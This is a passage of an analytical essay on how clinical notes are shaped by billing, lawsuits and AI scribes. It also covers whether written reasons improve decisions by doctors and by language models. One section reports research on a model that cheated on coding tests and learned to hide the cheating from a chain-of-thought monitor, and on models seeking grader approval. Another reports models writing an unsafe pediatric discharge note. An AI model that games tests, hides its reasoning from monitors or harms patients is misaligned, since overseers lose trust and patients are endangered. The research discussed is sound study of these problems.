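3. The doctor also writes, "Considered keeping him in for observation; decided against it after two normal troponins." The risk now scores high as well, and so does the visit.

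The patient, the tests and the outcome are identical in all three, but the bill goes from level 3 to level 5. The reform therefore rewards doctors for writing what an auditor most wants to read, including the reason for sending the man home, which regulators' documentation rules mostly don't require. That is a clear improvement on paying doctors for recording eardrum examinations.

Paying for the sentence also makes it weaker evidence. Suppose that, before insurers paid for it, doctors wrote "considered admission" in 40% of cases where they had seriously considered it and 2% of cases where they had not. The sentence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.02, or 20. If payment raised those shares to 90% and 45%, the ratio would fall to 2. Far more notes would contain the sentence, but a reader who found it would learn much less about whether the doctor had seriously considered admission.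 These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. But a fall in the ratio is hard to avoid whenever an insurer pays for a sentence and can't check the thought behind it.

### How much of a note is copied?

Copying an earlier note saves even more work than a template. Wang and colleagues (2017) analysed 23,630 inpatient progress notes at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where the EHR recorded the origin of each piece of text. Clinicians had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36% from elsewhere in the system.

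Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) compared more than 100 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system and found that half of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The duplicated share rose from 33% in notes from 2015 to 54% in those from 2020. Part of that rise probably comes from the method, because the dataset began in 2015 and the first notes had few earlier ones to match.

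Much copied text is true, because conditions such as diabetes persist from one day to the next. But a copied assessment can mislead an auditor by putting old reasoning under a new date. If the man with chest pain had stayed in hospital, "heart attack unlikely, troponins normal" could have reappeared on the third day above an abnormal troponin result. The entry would look as if it had been written that day, and only the edit history would show that it had been copied.

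Payment may be one reason doctors copy text, but they also do it because they are busy and the software makes it easy. The software alone can't explain how long American notes are, though, because Downing and colleagues (2018) reported that they were nearly four times as long as notes written in other countries with the same vendor's software. Differences in payment and in the fear of lawsuits are the obvious candidates.

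If the counting rules were the main cause of long notes, notes should have become shorter after the 2021 reform removed those rules. Apathy and colleagues (2022) followed about 300,000 American clinicians into the first months of the reform. The clinicians billed fewer visits at level 3 and more at levels 4 and 5, but the length of their notes and the time they spent on them did not change meaningfully. However, they had only a few months to change their habits, and their software still contained the old templates. The large studies of copied text end before the reform, so they can't show whether copying has declined since.

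### Do AI scribes raise the bill?

AI scribes spread while doctors were still adjusting to the new scale, and they suit it well because they can record each condition the patient mentions and each option the doctor discusses. Some vendors sell them on that basis. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, quote one company's claim that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance".

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), one of the better-controlled studies, finds that AI scribes have a small effect on billing. It compared 698 UCSF physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption, and measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare uses to price services. Adopters billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit and 1.81 more per week, worth about $3,044 a year for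 each physician. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week, which UCSF puts at a 2.8% increase.

If 0.80 more visits a week is a 2.8% rise, the physicians had about 29 visits a week. Billing an extra 0.04 RVUs for each of those visits adds about 1.2 RVUs, roughly two-thirds of the 1.81 increase. The rest came from additional visits. The study doesn't show whether the higher bills reflected more services, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for a higher level than the visit justifies). The physicians also chose whether to use the scribe.

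Other estimates vary widely. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a study at five academic health systems that found only $167 a month in additional revenue per adopter, from seeing more patients. The study covered 8,581 clinicians, according to Shryock (2026) in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*. Frost, Collier and colleagues, in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, projected a gain of $2,629 a month per clinician at McLeod Health, a group of hospitals in the Carolinas. They compared a small pilot group with its own earlier billing and had no control group. Level 4 visits by established patients rose by 3.8%, and the number of established patients seen rose by 8.5%, even though management had asked clinicians to use the time saved to go home earlier.

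McLeod also appears in the policy debate. *Administrative AI* (2026) is the Peterson Health Technology Institute's report of a workshop it held for hospitals, insurers and investors. It cites an unnamed health system that gained $1,004 per clinician per month. HIT Consultant attributes the same figure to McLeod, from a report on the scribe vendor Suki. This figure and the earlier McLeod figure are therefore not independent evidence, and they differ by a factor of more than two.

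The largest claimed effect comes from Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*. In a large academic network, physicians who gained access to a scribe produced about 20% more work RVUs a month, with five or six more visits and about three more visits at levels 4 and 5. Aslim and colleagues argue that the move to higher levels reflects care the physicians actually delivered, because the scribe captures each visit more completely.

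That inference doesn't follow, because RVUs also rise when a doctor delivers the same care as before and the scribe documents it better. The three additional high-level visits don't necessarily show a shift to more complex patients either. If at least half of all visits already fall in the top two levels, five or six extra visits with the usual mix would include about three at those levels.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined six health systems that had adopted AI scribes. By 2024 they billed between 53% and 73% of established patients' visits at level 4 or 5, an increase of seven to 12 percentage points since 2018. For new patients the increase was 12 to 20 points. But the analysis can't separate the effect of the scribes from that of the 2021 reform of the coding rules, because most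 scribes arrived near the end of the period and there was no comparison group.

### Better capture or inflation?

In private, investors, insurers and providers all think it "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity", according to Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson institute (Advisory Board, 2026). They disagree publicly about what to call the increase.

Hospitals attribute the higher bills to more complete records, which they call better capture. An executive at Riverside Health in Virginia told Healthcare Brew, in *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, that doctors who write up their notes hours later forget part of the visit and so never bill for it. On this view, the old bills were too low. Trilliant Health is wrong to add that fraud on this scale would take a conspiracy among vendors or unrelated hospitals, because hospitals that face the same price list and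 buy similar software will shift their billing in the same direction without coordinating.

Insurers regard the rise in complex coding as inflation. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers, reports in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* that hospitals are coding more admissions as complex without documenting the additional care that complexity usually brings. For example, at the hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth rose fastest, many patients coded with it never received a treatment such as a transfusion. BCBSA puts the national cost of aggressive AI-enabled coding at about $2.3 billion. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a later estimate of $942 million through 2025.

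Comparing a diagnosis with its treatment is a sensible test because it checks the chart against what the hospital did. But it isn't conclusive, since a woman with mild anaemia may need only iron tablets and still have been diagnosed correctly. BCBSA also infers AI's role from the pattern of claims.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) calls such allegations "unsubstantiated". Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise to older and sicker patients, the move of simple cases out of hospital, and changed coding rules. As evidence, it cites the case-mix index, a measure of how sick patients are, which rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals' own diagnosis codes determine that index, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. The AHA has better support for its point that insurers have themselves faced lawsuits for exaggerating how ill their members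 are. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the companies that sell the billing tools blame the billing system.

Both sides can be right, because a scribe may make the bill more accurate and still raise spending if insurers set their prices when doctors were leaving things out. PHTI makes this point, and its participants generally favoured lowering the prices. Some insurers use a blunter method. In October 2025, Cigna began cutting many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports them, according to Dai and colleagues. The AHA complains that such programmes often cut payment without anyone reviewing the record. Doctors who write their own notes may then lose money because other doctors use scribes.

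A recording of the visit could settle many individual disputes. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, much as researchers have done with hidden recorders. Trilliant Health argues that the evidence for such audits already exists, but often it isn't kept for long. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for 30 days, and *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that some tools may not store them at all. An insurer that questions a claim three months later has only the software-drafted note. An audit would also miss any reason the doctor didn't say aloud.

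### Charting for a lawyer

A doctor who fears a lawsuit has other reasons to pad a note. In defensive charting, the doctor writes for a future lawyer rather than for the next clinician. Line 11 of the chest pain note, which records that the man understood the advice and agreed, may accurately describe a careful conversation. But if the department's template adds the same sentence to every discharge, it is almost no evidence about this man, for the same reason as a sentence added for payment. It also makes the troponin results harder for the next doctor to find.

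Some defensive entries direct blame at colleagues. "Cardiology called at 16:10 and 16:40, no reply" helps explain a delay, but it also identifies cardiology to a jury as the party at fault. Insurers usually advise recording the calls and leaving out the complaint.

The same fear can make a doctor write less. Hospital lawyers commonly advise staff to keep speculation about fault and any mention of an incident report out of the chart. If the man came back at midnight with a heart attack, his doctor might well think, "I stopped worrying about his heart because we had no beds." Hardly any doctor would write that in the record, although it would be the most useful sentence there for anyone trying to prevent the next case.

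When patients can read their notes, doctors have another reader to consider. In the first large trial of open notes, published by Delbanco and colleagues in 2012, between 3% and 36% of doctors, depending on the question and the site, said they had changed what they wrote. Some of those changes will have been improvements, such as plainer language, but others may have removed a suspicion of cancer or alcohol dependence that a colleague needed to know about.

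### Protected channels

American law gives clinicians a place to speak outside the chart, which is meant to recover some of this candour. After a death, a hospital may hold a peer review, in which colleagues examine what went wrong. State laws generally keep these discussions out of malpractice suits, and the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 added a federal privilege for material that hospitals assemble for a patient safety organization. The theory is that doctors will admit mistakes only if the admission can't be used against them in court.

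The privilege covers the discussion but not the underlying facts. The man's widow could still obtain his chart and the audit log, and question the doctor under oath, but she could not obtain the minutes in which the doctor told colleagues about the shortage of beds. If the doctor gave a tidier reason in the chart, the hospital would know the real reason but she wouldn't.

This is the main objection to the privilege, and in 2004 Florida's voters acted on it by amending the state constitution to give patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents". In 2017 the state's supreme court held that the federal law did not override that right. There is also some evidence that hospitals can be more open without facing more claims. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims and lawsuits fell after the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and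 offering compensation. The study had no control group, so other changes in Michigan may have contributed.

Psychotherapy notes are another protected channel, but clinicians write them during treatment rather than after a disaster. The HIPAA privacy rule defines them as a mental health professional's notes on the content of a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the record. Most disclosures need the patient's specific authorization, insurers can't demand the notes as a condition of payment, and patients have no right under HIPAA to see them.

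The rule limits what a therapist can hide in this way. Medication, session times, test results, and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan and progress don't count as psychotherapy notes, wherever the therapist writes them. The therapist can still keep a half-formed suspicion private. The objection about hidden errors also remains, since a patient harmed by a therapist's misreading of a session may never see where the error began.

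### When training rewards the trace

Developers face a similar problem when they train a model. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated its plan to cheat in its chain of thought, where a monitor could detect it. When the researchers penalised the model for such statements, it eventually learned to leave them out and continued to cheat.

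Suppose a passed test earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, cheating always passes, and the monitor deducts 0.9 points for a stated intention to cheat.

- An honest attempt earns 0.3 on average.
- Cheating openly earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.
- Cheating without mentioning it earns 1.

Penalising a model when its written reasoning reveals cheating makes open cheating the worst choice, but silent cheating is still the best. The penalty may seem to work early in training, because the model rarely tries silent cheating and training can strengthen only what the model tries. Later, the model cheats again, but its reasoning no longer shows it. A rule that pays clinicians for writing "considered admission" has the same weakness, since writing the phrase takes less effort than considering whether to admit the patient.

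Buyers of clinical software can exert this kind of pressure without training a model. Frost and colleagues report that when McLeod Health chose its AI scribe, evaluators scored each vendor's notes for accuracy, readability and billing quality. A vendor that wants to be chosen therefore has a reason to tune its model to produce notes that score well on billing.

Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid applying strong training pressure directly to the chain of thought, even though this means accepting some ugly text. Two developers have described similar practices. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said that monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or users' preferences. Anthropic said in February 2025 that it had not applied its usual character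 training to the thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In July 2025, researchers from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged developers to consider how their training choices affect monitorability.

These statements are more than a year old, and the first two concern particular models. A hospital would need a similar statement about the model it is buying, and would have to trust the developer that it was true. DeepSeek's decision to train R1 on clean, readable reasoning shows that developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to shape the text.

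Keeping graders away from the chain of thought doesn't remove all the pressure on it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes one may change the other. Training can also teach a model to seek the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted. The study covered only one run of an older model, relied on planted beliefs, and tested the models' behaviour rather than the honesty of their reasoning. But a model trained to seek a grader's approval may write the reasoning it believes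 the grader wants to read, much as a doctor may write notes for the insurer.

Alongside its policy, OpenAI decided to hide the raw chain of thought from users. It did not want to show them text that it had not trained to be acceptable, and it also cited competitive advantage. The hidden text thus became a protected channel that the developer's monitors can read but the patient, the doctor and usually the hospital cannot. Peer review protects a discussion held after the event, and the patient can still get the notes that the doctor wrote at the time. Hiding the chain of thought withholds the text written at the time of the decision from people outside the company.

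## Does having to write down reasons change decisions?

Requiring doctors to record their reasons might improve their decisions as well as their records, because someone who has to defend a choice in writing may choose differently. The best test of this idea concerns antibiotics for colds.

Viruses cause colds, flu and most acute bronchitis, so antibiotics don't help, but doctors often prescribe them anyway, partly because patients expect a prescription. In a trial published in 2016, Meeker and colleagues randomly assigned 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of three measures for 18 months. One measure was a prompt in the EHR called "accountable justification". The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), describes how the prompt worked.

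When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, an alert summarized the guideline against it and asked the clinician to type a reason, with no menu of ready-made ones. The alert warned that the text would go into the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If the clinician typed nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician who cancelled the order didn't have to give a reason. The alert didn't appear for patients with chronic conditions that might make the guideline inapplicable.

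The other two measures were a list of alternative treatments and a regular email comparing the clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers. The table shows the share of visits for these illnesses at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic.

| Group | At the start | At month 18 | Fall beyond that of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
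| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |

The prompt reduced prescribing by about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). The rate fell by 18 points in practices that had the prompt, but it also fell by 11 points in control practices, which received none of the three measures. Clinicians in the control practices had taken the same short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching their prescriptions, and prescribing of this kind was already declining. The prompt's effect is still large, because without it the final rate would have been about 12% instead of 5%.

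The trial doesn't show that writing reasons improves a doctor's thinking. The benefit came from cancelled orders, and clinicians who cancelled didn't have to write a justification. According to the protocol, the prompt might work by reminding doctors of the professional norm, exposing their choice to colleagues, and making prescribing more work than not prescribing. Some doctors may have cancelled because they couldn't think of a good reason, and others because typing one was a nuisance. The patient benefits either way, but only the first group reconsidered the decision on its merits.

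### The pilot and the follow-up

A smaller pilot at a Chicago clinic found no significant effect. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016) randomized 27 internists and a nurse practitioner to the same measures. Over the year, inappropriate prescribing fell overall from 24.7% of visits to 5.2%, ending at 4.7% among clinicians with the justification prompt and 5.9% among those without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.98 (confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29), so the prompt could have more than halved the odds of prescribing or more than doubled them, and the pilot was too small to contradict the main trial.

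Ten doctors at the clinic did not take part in the study, and their rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. Participants had volunteered, so they may have been readier to change, but the researchers suspect that being observed also had a strong effect. They also looked for signs that doctors were avoiding scrutiny by recording a different diagnosis, such as one that justifies an antibiotic, and found none.

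The benefit of the prompt faded once the researchers switched it off, so 18 months of justifying prescriptions had apparently not changed most doctors' habits. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a 12-month follow-up of the main trial. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% among controls, which shrank the gap from 8.1 points to 1.6. Only the group that had received emails comparing them with their peers still prescribed significantly less than controls. The researchers suggest that doctors quickly noticed the missing prompt, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

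Evidence from other settings is limited. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* (Alshehri, Alshaiban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight randomized trials in children and found that measures involving accountability and feedback worked more consistently than stand-alone software prompts. None of the trials tested a written justification.

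### Why doctors type "Gjgfh"

Hospitals have required written reasons on a much larger scale when doctors override drug-safety alerts. These alerts warn a doctor who is ordering a drug about problems such as an allergy or an interaction with another drug.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 95% of them. The software prompted them to choose a reason from a menu, but for 38% of overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected", and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. Doctors typed their own text for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

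An older American study had similar results. Grizzle and colleagues (2007) examined a year of overrides at six Veterans Affairs medical centres, where doctors were required to type a reason for overriding a critical drug-interaction warning. According to *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, doctors gave no reason in 53% of cases. Pharmacists could use only 43% of the reasons they were given, and some of the others were sarcastic. As a result, about 20% of critical overrides came with a useful explanation.

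Even a sensible reason may be a stock phrase. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before" among the most common reasons for overriding an alert. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overrides in primary care, doctors chose "will monitor as recommended" for 44%. They chose "other" for 98 overrides but explained only 18. Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate. Still, "will monitor" commits the doctor to a follow-up that a reviewer can check, by looking in the chart for the blood test that should have followed.

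A decision can be right even when the recorded reason is empty. Two pharmacists in Riyadh checked 307 overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate. The sample overrepresented rarer alerts, and reweighting it to match the real mix gives about 87%. Doctors who are right to dismiss an alert nearly nine times out of ten will learn to dismiss it without reading it, which is dangerous when the alert matters. For newly recorded drug allergies, only 16 of 37 overrides were appropriate.

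The antibiotic prompt appeared much less often than these alerts. In the year before the Chicago pilot, the 28 clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 1,267 eligible visits for respiratory infections of all kinds, or about 45 each, so a prompt on every one of those prescriptions would have appeared less than once a week per clinician. Inpatient doctors in Riyadh saw more than three alerts for every drug they ordered. The antibiotic prompt also cited a guideline that applied to most of the patients it appeared for, had no menu to click through, and left a visible mark in the chart if the doctor ignored it.

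No study has varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unclear. Visibility alone can't be enough, because the reasons at the Veterans Affairs centres went to the pharmacist who received the order. *Clinicians’ Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing* recommends that health systems consider requiring a reason for antibiotic prescriptions in general. That would help anyone studying why doctors prescribe them, but a prompt that also appears for every obvious pneumonia may soon get the same kind of answers as the alerts in Riyadh.

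### Listing the evidence for and against

Doctors responding to the antibiotic prompt justify a decision, while those using structured reflection write something closer to a differential diagnosis. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the usual procedure. The doctor reads a case and gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and expected findings that are absent. The doctor then proposes alternatives and makes the same lists for each.

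A doctor who first thought the woman with sharp chest pain had pneumonia would have to write "clear x-ray" in the second list. These experiments compare people who had to write out the alternatives with people who did not, which the studies of missing differentials could not do.

The results are mixed. Two reviews rated guided reflection among the most effective and consistent ways to improve diagnostic accuracy, and Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, note earlier gains in internal medicine and general practice. But in a later experiment by Kathryn Lambe, who led one of the reviews, neither a short nor a long version made students more accurate. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, had 186 students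 diagnose fictional cases with one of these versions or from first impressions.

*Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients* tested whether reflection helps learners get better at diagnosis. They had a little over four minutes to answer nine questions about each case, halfway through it or just before giving their final diagnosis. The reflection brought no added benefit either.

Experience may explain part of the disagreement. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes experiments by Mamede and colleagues in which conscious deliberation made residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. A list of findings that are "expected but absent" helps only if the writer knows what to expect. A student who doesn't know that a clot in the lungs can cause pain on breathing in won't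 list that pain as absent. According to the review, though, the residents may have done better simply because they had more time.

This is moderate evidence that writing out alternatives helps trained doctors with hard cases, but there is little evidence that it helps with easy ones. Most of it comes from written cases. A doctor on a busy shift who has to fill in the same lists for every patient may do so without much thought, as can happen with drug alerts.

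### When an AI scribe writes the reasoning

If writing an assessment sometimes changes a doctor's mind, a doctor who lets an AI scribe write it may lose that chance to reconsider. Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool cognitive off-loading. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, one clinician said that while writing notes, they still had insights about patients that had not occurred to them in the room.

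Off-loading also has benefits. Another clinician in the same study used to write notes at night after putting a child to bed. Physicians interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* said a scribe let them look up a patient's history or place orders while the patient was talking. One called it "such a relief" to have only one cognitive task at a time. A doctor who listens better may collect better evidence, which could outweigh the loss of some thinking afterwards.

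Hardly any research measures the net effect of writing down reasons on decisions. Chen and colleagues note that evaluations of scribes have mainly covered note quality, productivity, burnout and satisfaction. They rely partly on research into other kinds of writing to assess the effect on thinking. That research suggests that people who write with a language model remember less of the text and feel less ownership of it. Chen and colleagues want trainees to show that they can write a good note before they get a scribe, to guard against what they call "never-skilling", where trainees never learn the skill.

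*AI Scribes* cites a more direct warning from a study of AI-drafted assessments of patients before anaesthesia. Experts rated most of the drafts positively but judged that about one in six would make clinical decisions worse. That figure is hard to interpret without similar ratings of assessments that doctors wrote themselves.

*Beyond Time Saved* cites research on decision-support software but acknowledges that the findings may not transfer. In one study of prescribing, wrong advice from the software led clinicians to abandon a correct judgement in about 5% of cases. In another, physicians who could consult ChatGPT diagnosed no better than those who could not, although ChatGPT alone did better than both groups. The article interprets this as a sign that the physicians engaged only superficially with the output. But physicians who simply copied ChatGPT would have matched its score, so the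 result is at least as much evidence that they ignored good advice as that they trusted it too readily.

The missing experiment would randomly assign doctors to write the assessment or edit a scribe's draft, and compare their diagnoses and treatment. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* proposes that scribes ask doctors to confirm or refine the key conclusions instead of filling them in. For the man with chest pain, the scribe could write up the history and tests but leave line 7, on why a heart attack was unlikely, for the doctor. The antibiotic trial suggests that such questions might work if the scribe asks them only about a few consequential decisions. If it asks about every line, doctors will probably click "confirm" without thinking.

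### Do models decide better when they must give reasons?

Requiring language models to write out their reasoning before answering has had widely varying results on clinical tasks. One might expect the requirement to help models more than it helps doctors, because the written reasoning can be part of a model's calculation.

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering 95 models and 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. Each model did each task twice, once giving only the answer and once reasoning step by step first. Reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models (86%). Weaker models lost the most, but GPT-4o also lost 3.5 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1. The losses were larger when the reasoning was long, and smaller when it stayed close to the medical concepts in the original text.

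Most of these tasks involve reading, such as extracting drug names from a note or assigning a code to a diagnosis, which is different from deciding whether to send a patient home. Finding a drug name takes few steps, and each additional sentence is another chance to introduce an error. DeepSeek-R1 writes a chain of thought without being asked, so its result reflects the effect of requesting additional reasoning. Many of the other models are now old.

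*Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection* also reports different results for models that already reason and those that don't. The researchers asked models to find surgical complications in patient records and to fill in a "think" field before giving a conclusion. Adding the field improved ordinary models significantly but reasoning models only a little. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that turning on the "thinking" mode of Qwen models made them slightly more accurate on medical questions but also slightly less likely to decline to answer.

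The same prompt can help with one clinical task and harm another. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested a prompt that combined several techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and worked examples. GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, but its score for the differential diagnosis fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. The score is the share of correct options that the model selected, so with this prompt GPT-4o left out more of the conditions it should have considered. The study used only 36 cases, some of which served as the worked examples, and few of the differences were statistically significant. It also can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the examples.

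### One-sided and two-sided reasoning

The content of the required reasoning may matter more than its presence. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to predict which of 3,228 intensive care patients would die in hospital. They took each risk score from the probability the model gave to answering "yes" or "no". When the models answered immediately, their confidence ranged widely between 50% and 100%. When one model, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned first, its confidence was at least 99.98% for every patient. A hospital with one free monitored bed could not use such scores to decide who needs it most.

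The researchers found two causes. In 72% of cases, gpt-oss-120b ended its reasoning with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which almost completely determined the next word. The model also tended to cite only evidence for the outcome it had settled on. Adding one sentence that told the model to weigh the evidence for survival and for death reduced the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 0.236 to 0.205, with the risk now estimated from ten repeated answers. The added sentence barely changed how well the model ranked patients.

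Jang and colleagues then trained a model to write one rationale for each outcome and then give its answer, with no verdict in between. Across five sets of patient records, it scored 17% higher than the strongest rival language-model method at identifying the patients who died or developed sepsis, and the average gap between predicted and actual risk was 83% smaller. This gives some support to requiring a case for each alternative, as structured reflection does, though the training may explain part of the gain. But the record would show only the evidence for survival and the evidence for death, and an auditor also needs to know why the model considered one more likely. An explanation added after the score would provide this without affecting the prediction, though it might not be the real reason.

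A model may also need to conclude that no answer is safe. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from medical exam questions and told five models that they could abstain. The models still chose a wrong option about 70% of the time. A prompt that encouraged them to abstain when uncertain reduced that rate to about 48%. Grok 3 improved the most, from 75% to 29% on one set of questions, but it also answered fewer of the intact questions correctly. The other four models' accuracy on the intact questions fell by only about one percentage point.

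The researchers also tested the models with requests that doctors had designed to provoke unsafe answers. One request described a five-year-old with three days of pain in the lower right abdomen, a fever and several signs of appendicitis, and asked for a note discharging the child with antibiotic tablets. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the note with or without the safety prompt. In some of these responses, the model named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis but still wrote the discharge note.

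## Can a reviewer catch bad reasoning from the record?

A competent reader should notice the contradiction if a model names appendicitis as a child's leading diagnosis and then writes a note sending the child home. Most bad reasoning is harder to spot, because a model can leave out a finding, invent one, or never mention a dangerous alternative and still write a note that reads well.

### How charts reach a reviewer

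Hospitals never review the reasoning in most charts, so it matters how they choose the ones they do review. Peer review usually covers cases already flagged by a death, a complaint or an incident report. In a sampled audit, staff pull a batch of records regardless of outcome and check them against a list, as Gkiala did with signatures in Romford. Audits suit items that are either present or absent, but it is harder to write a checklist item for whether an argument is sound.

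A trigger tool searches records for events that often follow a mistake, such as an unexpected return visit. Al-Mutairi and colleagues used records from such a search, in which software had flagged 886 primary care patients who unexpectedly went into hospital or came back. They added 414 unflagged patients for comparison and dropped flagged records with too little information. At least two people reviewed each of the remaining 1,169 records. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, tested triggers on patients who had died, because the most serious failures of care tend to appear in that group.

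Triggers select cases by outcome. If the man with chest pain comes back with a heart attack, his chart goes to a reviewer. If his doctor reasoned just as badly about a man who did have reflux, probably nobody will review the chart. Even a flagged chart may reveal little about the cause of an error. In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, reviewers could say whether the patient, the clinician or the system had contributed to a missed diagnosis, but could not consistently be more specific. The researchers suggest interviewing the clinicians.

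Patients who read their own notes can check facts that no colleague could. Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed American patients who had read at least one note. About 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those called it serious. The survey relied on patients' own judgment of what was a mistake, and those who had found one may have been more likely to respond. Patients are also better placed to correct a record of what they said than to judge whether the clinician should have considered a clot.

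### How often do reviewers agree?

If errors are rare, two reviewers who almost always answer "no error" will agree almost all the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. In *Application of the emergency medical services trigger tool to measure adverse events*, two reviewers gave the same answer about one kind of adverse event in 690 of 710 ambulance records (97.2%), but kappa was only 0.276.

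In the English general practice study *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, reviewers rarely agreed on which consultations contained a missed opportunity. Pairs of reviewers independently sorted 2,064 consultations into those with no new diagnosis, an accurate new diagnosis or a missed opportunity. They agreed on 79.4% (kappa 0.63), but mostly on consultations in which nothing had gone wrong. At least one reviewer saw a missed opportunity in 207 consultations, and both saw one in only 35.

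We can use those figures to estimate kappa for the relevant question, whether there was a missed opportunity. If both reviewers flagged about the same number of consultations, that would be 121 each, or 5.9%.

- Observed agreement: (35 + 1,857) / 2,064 = 91.7%
- Agreement expected by chance: 0.059² + 0.941² = 89.0%
- κ = (0.917 − 0.890) / (1 − 0.890) ≈ 0.25

Agreement on missed opportunities did not improve with practice. It fell from 19.8% in the first half of the sessions to 13.2% in the second, though the numbers were small. When the reviewers considered the records together, both saw a missed opportunity in 89 of the 105 consultations where either did, and the study's 4.3% error rate comes from those 89. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also lead a reviewer to defer to a more confident colleague.

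For scores, as opposed to yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the notes:

ICC = variance between notes / (variance between notes + variance from raters and chance)

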